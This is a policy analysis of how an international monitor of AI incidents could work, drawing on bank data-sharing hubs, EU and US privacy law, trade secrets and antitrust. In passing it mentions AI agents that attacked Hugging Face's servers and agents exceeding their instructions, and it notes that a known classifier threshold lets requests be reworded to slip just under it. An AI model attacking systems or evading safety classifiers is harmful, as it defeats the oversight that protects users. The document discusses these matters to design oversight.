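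### The International Data Hub

In 2013 this informal exchange became the International Data Hub at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks. The Hub does not wait for anyone to suspect a problem. Banks report on a fixed schedule, and the data pass through three sets of hands:

1. Each bank fills in a standard template for its home supervisor. The template covers its largest exposures to other institutions, where it gets its funding, and what it owns and owes, broken down by country, sector and market.
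2. The supervisor sends the data to the Hub, where staff combine them into monthly and quarterly datasets.
3. The Hub sends confidential reports on links between the banks and on their shared exposures to named staff at the home supervisors.

The banks answer to their own supervisors under national law. The supervisors share data under a multilateral agreement, which a group of their senior officials oversees. Besides the supervisors, only some international institutions have any access to the data. According to the BIS, they can receive special reports if the data is aggregated and all the home supervisors approve.

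That secrecy is the banks' main protection, and they worried about it from the start. When the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, proposed the template, two industry groups asked it to clarify who could use the data and how the data would stay confidential, according to GFMA, one of the groups.

If a bank refuses to report, its home supervisor has to deal with it. A regulator can penalise even a foreign bank for withholding information. In July 2026, in a case unrelated to the Hub, Sweden's Swedbank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million because the bank had withheld information from New York's state regulator, Morrison Foerster reports. The penalty was not for any money laundering.

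The Hub took almost five years to open after Lehman's failure, even though supervisors had a working template and strong reasons to hurry. It opened with only part of its data. The FSB planned to start with exposures between institutions, then add funding, and finally full balance sheets. By 2023, ten years after the launch, 30 banks from 11 jurisdictions contributed to at least one of its datasets, including 25 of the banks that regulators consider most important to the world economy, more than 80% of that group.

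### Twenty-five collections of derivatives data

A parallel effort on derivatives went worse, because authorities collected the data before agreeing how to combine them. *Derivatives* are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. In 2009 the G20 agreed that firms should report all privately negotiated derivatives to databases called *trade repositories*. Five years later, 25 repositories were open or announced across 11 jurisdictions, according to the FSB (2014).

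Adding up figures from repositories in different countries can count the same contract twice. If a bank in Paris and a bank in New York sign a $100 million contract and each reports it to a repository at home, the total comes to $200 million. An analyst can remove the duplicate only if both records carry the same code for the contract.

The FSB compared three solutions. Authorities could copy all the records into one central database, leave them where they were and build a common system to find and combine them, or each collect raw data from the repositories and combine it themselves. Only the third was available in 2014, and the FSB found that it met only some of the authorities' needs. The other two were better, but both required standardised data and changes to national laws.

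### A code for every firm, and perhaps every model

The FSB considered common codes, including the *legal entity identifier*, essential whichever solution authorities chose. The identifier is a 20-character code for a single company or other legal entity. It links to a public record of the entity's official name, address and, where available, the companies that own it. A large bank is a group of many companies with similar names, and one firm might record a company as "Lehman Bros Intl" while another uses its full name. A computer can use the code to match the two records and the ownership data to add up exposures to the whole group.

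The FSB also wanted a code for each type of contract and another for each individual transaction. AI incident reports would need a similar set:

| Code in finance | What it identifies | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity identifier | A company | The same code, for developers, hosts and application providers | Many criminals and hobbyists would not have one |
| Unique product identifier | A type of contract | A code for each model version, including its instructions and filters | Hosted models can change every week |
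| Unique transaction identifier | A single contract | A case number for each incident | Someone has to decide which reports describe the same event |
| None | An agent | A code for each agent's run, linked to the company responsible | Agents can start other agents, and criminals can remove the code |

Companies could use the first code immediately, because AI firms are legal entities. The code for models would take more work. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model and release the result under a new name, so each model's code should link to a record of the model it was built from, just as a company's code links to its owners. If five chatbots in five countries began to give the same dangerous advice, investigators could check whether they shared a parent model.

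An agent is harder to identify than a company because it may exist for only an hour. The agent identifiers that Stein and colleagues proposed would help a monitor only if every host issued them in the same format.

### Banks and AI companies

National authorities can inspect, fine or close a bank because they grant the licence it needs to operate and can withdraw it. The Egmont Group and the BIS have no such powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments built better ways for national authorities to share data but still gave no global body direct power over banks. The euro area went further. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the area's largest banks, and it can inspect them, fine them and withdraw their licences. But euro area countries already shared a currency, a central bank and a body of EU law, and the world's governments have no comparable basis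 for a global AI inspector. The financial precedent better supports a network of national and regional authorities, each of which collects data from the companies within its jurisdiction.

AI companies generally don't need a licence to train or sell a model, and few countries have an authority with powers over them like those of a bank supervisor. A network would therefore have to wait for its members to acquire those powers, or start with the few that have them. But advanced AI is more concentrated than banking. The Hub needed 11 jurisdictions to cover most of the largest banks, while most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States and China. A few members could supply most of the data, but if either country were absent, smaller members could not make up for the missing data.

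States share data about banks because a bank failure in one country can cause banks in another to fail. Criminal misuse of AI and runaway AI agents cross borders in a similar way. A faulty chatbot can cause psychological harm in all countries at once, even though that harm does not spread from one country to the next. Governments would therefore have a reason to share data about it, though perhaps a weaker one for a country whose own companies profit from the chatbot.

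The Hub sends its reports to the supervisors of the countries where the banks have their headquarters. If an AI hub followed the same rule, officials in Washington and Beijing would see the warnings about a chatbot, but officials in Nairobi, where the student in the earlier example uses it, would not. An AI hub should also send reports to the countries where people use the products.

A reciprocity rule like Egmont's could shut out the same countries. Kenya, for example, has no large developer whose data it could offer in exchange. But its hospitals, banks and police see what happens to users, and no developer has that information. A network could accept reports of harm as a fair exchange for usage data.

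Suspicious-activity reporting fits criminal misuse best. A host that finds a gang's account could report it without fear of a lawsuit and without alerting the gang. American law also lets investigators, including some from abroad, send names through FinCEN to thousands of financial institutions and ask which have matching accounts. In the 2025 fiscal year, 1,065 such requests produced 64,259 matches. AI hosts could run similar searches, but unlike banks, many don't verify their customers' identities, so investigators would often have to search by payment details, network addresses or patterns of use instead of names.

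American law also expressly permits financial institutions to share information directly with each other about suspected money laundering and terrorism, and more than 7,200 have registered to do so. A similar permission would let an AI company warn its rivals about an account it had just banned.

For psychological harm, the Hub is the better model, because a monitor needs regular totals from companies even when they have no particular suspicion. Secrecy towards the customer would make no sense here, because a person whose chatbot has been reinforcing a delusion should be told about it.

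### Whether a network would be fast enough

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage in three days. A bank has 30 days to report a suspicious payment, a foreign unit may take six weeks to send an interim reply, and the Hub's most frequent data are monthly. A monitoring network that slow would have learned about the attack long after it ended. Hsu warns that even financial events are accelerating. An AI agent can copy a stolen password to a thousand others within seconds.

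This is a strong reason not to copy the deadlines, but a weaker reason to have a global inspector. The inspector would also have to get the logs, understand them and persuade someone to act. Only the company running the agents could shut them down within minutes. The quickest arrangement would let companies warn each other directly and simultaneously tell their national authorities, which could then investigate more slowly.

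A global inspector would have a clearer advantage over a network if a government wanted to protect its own developer. A network depends on each member to share damaging information about its own country's companies, and the review of 23 jurisdictions found that financial intelligence units often volunteer too little information even about ordinary criminals. Other countries could threaten to bar the developer from their markets, as New York could with Swedbank, but the Swedbank investigation began with a leak in 2016 and ended with a penalty ten years later.

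The time needed to build a network is also a problem. An AI hub could take five years, as the one for banks did, while open-weight models currently need only four to seven months to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. Supervisors in 2008 compared exposures before they had a formal institution for doing so. A few national authorities could likewise begin with one shared table of incidents by model version, provided they agreed on the incident codes before collecting data.

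## What does privacy law allow a monitor to see?

Under EU and US law, a monitor could fairly freely collect incident totals, such as a shared table of incidents by model version, because they contain little that privacy law protects. Investigators would soon want to read the conversations behind those totals, but the monitor would have almost no right to do so unless the user consented or legislators passed a new law.

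Suppose the study app that the student in Nairobi uses also has a student in Lisbon, who writes one night about killing herself. Her case could reach a monitor in four forms:

- *Totals*: 412 users in Portugal showed signs of suicidal planning this week.
- *A coded incident record*: woman, 18 to 24, Portugal, model version 3.2, self-harm, poor response, 14 October.
- *A pseudonymised conversation*: everything she and the chatbot wrote, with a code in place of her name and account.
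- *A raw conversation*: the same text with her account details.

### Personal data and what a company may do with it

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers *personal data*, any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. It also applies to American companies that offer a chatbot to people in the EU.

Under the rule of *purpose limitation*, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. The student wrote to the app for help, and passing her words to a monitor serves a different purpose. The GDPR treats statistics and scientific research as compatible purposes if there are safeguards, so counting cases like hers is easier to justify than investigating them.

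Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data, including health, sex life, religion and political opinions. To use these, a company needs an exception, such as the person's explicit consent or a law that allows the use for public health, research or another substantial public interest. Data on criminal offences can be used only under official control or where a specific law allows it. Two of the three test cases, psychological harm and criminal misuse, involve data with these extra protections. The third, agents that exceed their instructions, is often easier to monitor, because a log of an agent attacking a server may contain no information about any person unless the agent stole customer records.

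### Totals and incident records

Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published a draft test for anonymity in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The test is whether someone could isolate one person's record, link it to another dataset, or infer something specific about a person. A count of 412 users in Portugal would probably pass, but a table showing one suicidal 14-year-old in Malta might not, so a monitor would have to merge or leave out very small groups.

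Producing the totals also has to comply with the GDPR, because anonymising personal data is itself a use of that data, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains. A company that scans conversations for signs of psychosis is probably handling health data, even if it shares only a percentage. OpenAI has published such percentages, but a cautious company could refuse on legal grounds unless a law required it to provide them.

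A coded incident record can identify a person even if it has only a few fields. If a newspaper has reported that a young woman died in Lisbon on 14 October, anyone can use the report to match the record to her. A monitor could reduce this risk by collecting the month instead of the day and a multi-country region instead of the country, but duplicates would then be harder to spot.

### Conversations with the names removed

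In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on whether data with the names removed is still personal for an organisation that receives it. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It gave some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. People who had commented complained that nobody had told them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises three findings:

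1. A person's opinion is information about that person, so the comments related to their authors.
2. Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If the recipient really cannot identify the authors, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
3. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on what the collector knows.

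The case concerned the privacy rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines the key terms the same way.

A monitor could therefore receive the Lisbon student's conversation in coded form and, in principle, hold no personal data. The app would still have to tell its users that it shares conversations with a monitor. The EDPB adds that the recipient must be independent. If a hospital sends coded records to an institute that runs its own research, regulators judge the data from the institute's position. If a shop sends coded records to an agency that works on the shop's instructions, regulators judge the data from the shop's position, and it stays personal.

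Most conversations would probably remain personal data for a monitor because they can contain identifying details. The student, for example, may mention her university, her sister's name and the operation she had in March. The monitor's powers matter too, because the EDPB counts any way an organisation could reasonably identify people through someone else. In an earlier case, *Breyer* (2016), the Court found that internet addresses could be personal data for a website operator that had a legal way to obtain the names behind them. A monitor that could ask the app's operator to identify user 7F3 would be in a similar position. Giving a monitor the power to investigate cases could therefore bring its whole collection of coded conversations under the GDPR.

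Two bodies might avoid this if one held the coded conversations and the other investigated individuals, but they would need a legal barrier between them. According to Stephenson Harwood, the EDPB does not treat a contractual promise not to re-identify people as equal to a legal ban, because the parties can usually change or ignore a contract.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its *digital omnibus*, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, objected in a joint statement that this would "significantly narrow the concept of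 personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

National governments also resisted. In September they considered a compromise that kept the general definition of personal data but stated that pseudonymised data is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026). Their final position of 21 October keeps the definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White). It also calls for a more uniform way to report cybersecurity incidents across borders, through national contact points instead of one EU portal. A monitor of AI incidents might be able to build on that reporting system.

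None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The governments also want to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest". An AI company might then find it easier to train a model on the student's conversation than to show the conversation to a safety monitor.

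### What American law forbids

The main obstacle in American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats the contents of a message differently from other records about a customer. The U.S. Code's *Title 18* (2018) bars a company that provides a covered service to the public from knowingly disclosing contents "to any person or entity" unless an exception applies. That prohibition contains no exemption for text from which the company has removed the names.

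A company can disclose contents if the user consents. It can also do so where necessary to protect its own rights or property, which might cover the prompts of a gang attacking its servers but would hardly cover those of a depressed student. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, it can disclose contents to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as a body of the United States or one of its states. If someone were planning a poisoning, an AI company could therefore warn the FBI under this exception, but not a monitor in Geneva. Foreign governments can order companies to disclose contents if they have a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. An international organisation is not a foreign government, so it could not use such an agreement.

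A company may give records other than the contents of communications to anyone except a governmental entity, so it could send a gang's payment details and network addresses to an international monitor more freely than to the FBI. State laws and the company's own privacy promises might still prevent this.

Safety flags fall between contents and records. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) describes contents as including information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message. A flag showing that one user's message mentioned suicide arguably fits that description, though a national total of such flags would not reveal what any particular message contained.

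It isn't certain that the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn argues that it does, because courts have accepted for more than 20 years that data passing between a person and a website is an electronic communication. Pell and Salgado (2026) reach the same view of prompts in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, and lawyers on a panel described by Perkins Coie thought the Act probably covered many chatbots. A federal agent who obtained a warrant for ChatGPT data cited the Act, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an old template.

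The strongest argument against coverage is in the Act's text, where one of the two main prohibitions protects data only if a company holds it solely to store or process it for a customer and may not access it for other purposes. Many AI companies use consumers' chats to train models. In 2024 a California appeals court used similar reasoning to find that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act, because they use customers' content for their own business. The US Chamber of Commerce told the state's Supreme Court that this ruling "eliminates privacy protections" for billions of users, according to MLex (2025). If courts applied that reasoning to AI, conversations on a free chatbot could lose protection, while business customers' conversations might keep it because providers usually promise not to train on them.

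### Sending data to an international body

The GDPR has further rules for sending personal data to a *third country*, one outside the European Economic Area (EEA), or to an *international organisation*, a body that countries set up by agreement or that international law governs. These rules apply to an international organisation even if it is based inside the EEA. In 2025 the European Patent Organisation, which has its headquarters in Munich, became the first international organisation to receive an *adequacy decision*, the Commission's finding that it protects data well enough.

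Without an adequacy decision, a monitor would need other safeguards, such as a binding agreement between public bodies. Securities regulators have kept exchanging data with their counterparts abroad under a lighter version, an administrative arrangement that European privacy authorities approved in 2019. In either case, the people whose data is shared must have rights they can enforce. The law also makes exceptions for explicit consent, important public interests and saving a life, but regulators read these exceptions narrowly, and a weekly feed would not qualify.

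It is unclear whether these rules apply to a coded conversation that the monitor can't trace to anyone. The second finding in the SRB case suggests they might not, since the data would not be personal for the monitor. But the third suggests the sender's duties could depend on what the sender knows. Until a court decides, national authorities could keep the conversations and send only totals abroad, much as bank supervisors keep their own powers and share data through the Hub.

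| Data | EU law | US federal law | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | Outside the GDPR if nobody is identifiable; the company needs a legal basis to produce them | The Stored Communications Act does not bar disclosure | Whether companies may scan for signs of illness without consent or a specific law |
| Coded incident records | Personal for the company, and for the monitor if it can identify someone; health and crime data need an exception or a specific law | Account records may go to anyone except US government bodies | Whether a code such as "self-harm" counts as contents |
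| Pseudonymised conversations | Personal for the company; possibly not for an independent monitor with no means of identification | Contents, so disclosure needs consent or another exception | Whether EU transfer rules apply if the monitor can't identify anyone |
| Raw conversations | Personal, and often health data; usually need explicit consent or a specific law | Contents; the emergency exception does not cover an international body | Whether the Act covers chatbots, and whether accepting terms of service counts as consent |

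### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

A copyright case has forced an AI company to hand over conversations on a scale that would interest a monitor. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 and later sought ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced *Times* articles. On 13 May 2025, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The newspaper had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall might be especially likely to erase their chats.

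OpenAI objected that the order would make it break its privacy promises. One user who tried to join the case called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description because a private company was keeping the data for a lawsuit. The duty to save new logs ended in September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved.

The next dispute was about which conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had wanted 120 million, and OpenAI had offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It then proposed to search that sample and produce only the relevant chats, because more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to an essay in Common Dreams, he reasoned that users had a weaker privacy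 interest than people whose phones the police tap, because they had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business.

The case shows that a court can order this kind of disclosure and use a protective order to let only the parties' lawyers and experts examine the logs. But the court had power over OpenAI because the company was a defendant, and a monitor would not have that power.

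The sample also was not designed to detect a trend. Its 20 million conversations were spread over about two years, from December 2022 to November 2024, or roughly 190,000 a week. A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would appear in the sample about once every five weeks. A sample of 20 million conversations from a single week would contain about 20 cases, enough to detect a doubling.

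### Data access for researchers in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides a way to get data without a lawsuit. It applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, normally the one in the country where the platform has its EU base. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding, show how they will keep the data secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The project must concern *systemic risks* in the EU, which include serious harm to mental health and risks to the protection of minors. The regulator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks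 the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets.

This procedure for private data opened only in October 2025, and an application can take months before analysis begins, so it has had little time to produce findings. A separate right to study public posts is older and has led to more action. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Chatbot conversations are not public, so the right to study public posts would not help a monitor much.

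OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, far above the threshold. However, designating the search feature might not give access to ordinary conversations with the same chatbot. Article 40 would also be slow for early warning, since a request can take four months and covers one project. It might work best for investigating a signal already found in other data. Its vetting process would be worth copying, because an independent regulator rather than the company decides who gets access.

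### When there is nothing left to inspect

The GDPR requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, and often to delete a person's data on request. Many AI hosts delete business customers' prompts after about 30 days. If the student in Lisbon talked to the app every night for two months before her family complained, a host with that policy would have deleted the first half of the conversations, though the app might still have them. A host with zero data retention would have none of them. Even Wang's order, which stopped OpenAI from deleting data, did not cover customers with zero-retention contracts.

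A hospital may need zero data retention before it can let doctors enter patients' details into a model. Criminals and careless companies could want it for worse reasons, and a monitor could not distinguish these customers by the missing logs alone.

Companies can count flagged conversations before deleting them, which preserves the trend but not the evidence behind it. They can also keep some data longer than the rest. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. The EU's AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but ordinary chatbots are usually not classed as high-risk.

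The Stored Communications Act also lets American authorities ask a provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, but it does not give a monitor this power. A similar request, limited to one model version and a few weeks, would be much less intrusive than keeping everyone's chats indefinitely. But it could preserve only data that still exists, which is another reason to find signals quickly.

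### The case against building the channel

People tell chatbots things they have not told their families, and ask about abortions, debts, drug use, leaving a violent husband or losing their faith. Dozens of countries treat sex between men as a crime, and a monitor with worldwide membership would include some of them. A collection of flagged conversations would be an excellent source for a government that wanted to find gay men or dissidents. With one added category, a classifier that detects suicidal thoughts could also detect protest plans.

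The history of location data partly supports this fear. American police began to ask Google for data on everyone who had been near a crime scene, and these *geofence warrants* grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Pfefferkorn warns that *reverse prompt warrants*, for data on everyone who typed a certain prompt, could become common in the same way. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with geofence warrants. A monitor would push AI companies to do the opposite and store data in a form that outsiders can search.

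The courts could offer users limited help. In *Warshak*, a 2010 case about email, a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant for messages stored by a provider. Best Lawyers regards that ruling as the best basis for protecting chatbot prompts. But in February 2026, according to Common Dreams, Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that a defendant, Heppner, had lost any legal privilege in information by sharing it with Claude. The Stored Communications Act also restricts providers more than those who receive data from them. If an American company gave account records to a monitor, the FBI could get them from the monitor without the legal process it would normally need.

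Monitoring could do damage even if nobody abused it. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics had fallen after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Reading about terrorism is different from asking for help, so the effect on people in distress could be smaller or larger. At the rates OpenAI published, about 1.35 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning. If one in a hundred of them stopped writing about it for fear of being watched, that would be 13,500 people a week, some with nobody else to tell. The monitor would also record less distress and might conclude that the chatbot had become safer.

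### Safeguards

The simplest option is to collect less data, since totals are enough to detect most trends. Stein and colleagues suggest that people could consent to donate their chats, or that companies could use privacy-preserving analysis. Consent works better for research than for investigations, because a fraud gang will not give it and a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may not be able to.

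Researchers who do need text can work with it inside a secure computing environment instead of taking copies away. The EDPB's April 2026 guidelines on scientific research list this as a safeguard, along with pseudonymisation and confidentiality agreements, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

The hardest problem is preventing governments from misusing a monitor once it exists. Member states could agree by treaty that nobody may use its data to prosecute, deport or identify a person, and make re-identification a crime in their own laws. They could also require an independent body to approve new categories of harm before companies start scanning for them, so that one government could not have scanning for self-harm extended to extremism. Publishing logs of every query would make unannounced changes easier to notice. Companies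 can also refuse overbroad demands and tell users about their policy, as Pfefferkorn urges.

International organisations often have legal immunity, and treaties usually protect their archives from national courts and police. These protections would help a monitor refuse a government's demand for conversations. But immunity would also make it difficult for the student in Lisbon to sue if the monitor leaked hers, and the GDPR's safeguards for data transfers require enforceable rights. The treaty would need to give her somewhere else to complain, such as an independent tribunal with the power to order deletion and compensation.

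Governments can already demand the same conversations directly from companies under their own laws, and no treaty of this kind would stop them. The extra danger from a monitor therefore depends on how much it collects and whether it makes the data easier to search. That danger would be very small for a weekly table of totals but large for a permanent archive of flagged conversations with reversible codes.

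## What can companies and states refuse to disclose?

Even if the student in Lisbon let a monitor read her conversation, the company behind the chatbot could refuse to say why its filter missed her message or how the model had scored in tests of its responses to suicidal users. Governments also keep secrets about AI. An international body can compel only what states have agreed to, apart from rare orders by the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

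### What counts as a trade secret

World trade rules, which EU and American law follow closely, set three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company doesn't have to register a secret or prove its claim in advance. Trade-secret law mainly punishes theft and leaks, so it rarely lets a company refuse a regulator that has a legal right to demand the information. A monitor without that right would depend on companies to disclose voluntarily.

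Companies have a weak case for keeping broad figures on *usage by sector* secret, because OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar ones. They have a stronger case for withholding detailed figures. If a table showed that use by Danish hospitals had tripled, a rival could target those hospitals for sales. Recent figures are also sensitive. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and weekly usage figures could move a listed company's share price, so the monitor's staff would need rules against trading on them.

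Companies have a strong case for withholding their safety-classifier thresholds. A classifier scores each message and blocks those above the threshold, so anyone who learned that the threshold was 0.80 could reword a request until it scored 0.79. A monitor does not need the threshold if it has the classifier's version and error rates.

Unreleased test results are the hardest case. Rivals can use them to judge how good the next product will be, and even a failed experiment can save a competitor from repeating it. But a monitor wants to know before release if a model has become much better at hacking. One compromise is for the developer to tell a few named officials that a model has crossed an agreed level, without giving the score or the method.

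Incident logs can contain both secrets and facts that are merely embarrassing. A company can black out any source code or customer files in an agent's log, but the time at which the agent broke into a server would be of little use to a competitor. The victim also has its own records, and Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's permission to describe the attack.

Companies can label too much information a trade secret, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists trade-secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the EU's AI Act. A monitor could require companies to justify each data field they withhold and hand over the rest.

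Contracts keep some information secret that trade-secret law would not protect. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which records a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, notes that confidentiality clauses typically stop developers and the businesses using their models from seeing each other's data. As a result, each can plausibly blame the other after a harm occurs.

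### How regulators keep companies' secrets

The EU's AI Act lets officials collect secret information but requires them to keep it confidential. According to *Article 78* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this duty covers the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risks and use their powers. Margoni and King (2026) point out that this confidentiality has limits, because EU law allows some disclosures in the public interest.

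Officials must also delete the data once they no longer need it. This could make early warning harder, because testing for a trend requires months of old figures. To keep them, an authority would have to argue that it still needs them as a baseline.

In the United States, a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Freedom-of-information law also lets agencies withhold them from the public. A developer that shows test results to NIST therefore has some protection.

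Neither law was written for an international monitor. The American law applies to federal officials. Article 78 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement, but it does not mention international organisations. Companies would want equivalent protection before giving a monitor any data.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how states could protect confidential information that companies give a monitor. Under the treaty, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial chemical plants. The treaty has an annex on confidential information, and a commission settles disputes over leaks. OPCW staff normally have immunity from prosecution, but the organisation's head can waive it after a serious breach. The OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its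 staff, so a chemical company could see the leaker prosecuted and still get no money from the organisation. An AI developer with billions of dollars at stake in an unreleased model would probably want more protection, such as a compensation fund paid for by member states.

### Candid reports as evidence in court

Hoefer observes that a frank incident report is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to engineers, because it can show what a company knew and when. For example, a victim's lawyer could use OpenAI's admission that its staff let the tests continue after the alert of 27 June.

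GovAI wants to test a *safe harbour*, a protection for candid reports. Without one, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible. The experts in The Future Society's discussion found no ideal remedy. Heavy penalties discourage disclosure, compulsory reporting can produce empty paperwork, and voluntary reporting misses serious harms.

The main objections are the risk of shielding careless companies and victims' need for the evidence. OpenAI's internal findings may be the best proof available to the families suing it over ChatGPT.

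American aviation law offers a reasonable compromise. Nobody can use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but lawyers can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly keep a company's analysis of its mistakes out of court while leaving the logs available to victims. The protection should lapse if the company reported late or left out something important.

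*Legal privilege*, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is a less suitable ground for refusing disclosure. Companies sometimes have their lawyers commission an investigation, hoping to keep its findings secret, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 an American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed the report even without a lawsuit. Privilege also discourages sharing, since a company that shows a privileged document to a regulator can usually no longer withhold it from others. Congress made an exception that lets banks give such documents to their supervisors, including foreign ones, without losing the privilege. An AI monitor would need a similar exception.

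The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, does not want sharing information to trigger a duty to report. It would also keep the reporting of near misses voluntary, whereas GovAI wants it to be compulsory. The forum is right that companies will say less to each other if every conversation can start an official inquiry. But under its rule, six companies could know about a serious weakness that no government had heard about. It would be better to base the duty on the event, so that telling a competitor neither creates nor removes the duty.

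### Antitrust and the slowdown lawsuit

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. American courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Lawyers worry that warning a rival about a fraud gang's account could raise antitrust problems, even though it is very different from price-fixing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from the Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model through its answers, and had not discussed how to counter it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety test by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only public models,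 perhaps because of antitrust concerns. Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse, and Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation too.

The fear became more concrete on 18 September 2026, when four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement took place largely in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded in agreement the same day. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's Sam Altman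 replied that the work need not wait for one.

The suit concerns the pace of development, so even a win for the subscribers would not make sharing incident reports illegal. It could still make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between rivals.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from regulators would help. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited a case in which professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, and the Supreme Court rejected their defence that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

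As the September suit illustrates, federal agencies can use guidance to tell companies what they will tolerate, but they cannot use it to stop private citizens from suing. Just Security had made this point in August and noted that guidance had also fallen short in cybersecurity. In 2014, federal agencies announced that antitrust law should not block the sharing of cyber threat information. Companies remained unsure, and 20 months later Congress passed a law to protect them.

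Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks want a similar law for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that share information about listed risks, including cyberweapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. It would also protect agreements to delay a model, if the companies notified the Justice Department first. A company that was sued would have to prove it acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks. Just Security's article supports the bill, but its writers work with an institute that advised the sponsors.

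The bill would help with hacking and runaway agents, but its list does not include psychological harm. It also uses the 2015 cybersecurity law's definition of who may share information. That definition excludes foreign powers, and a monitor run by several governments might count as one.

Opponents of the industry's request for an exemption suspect the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Law360 reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the Trump administration described it as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

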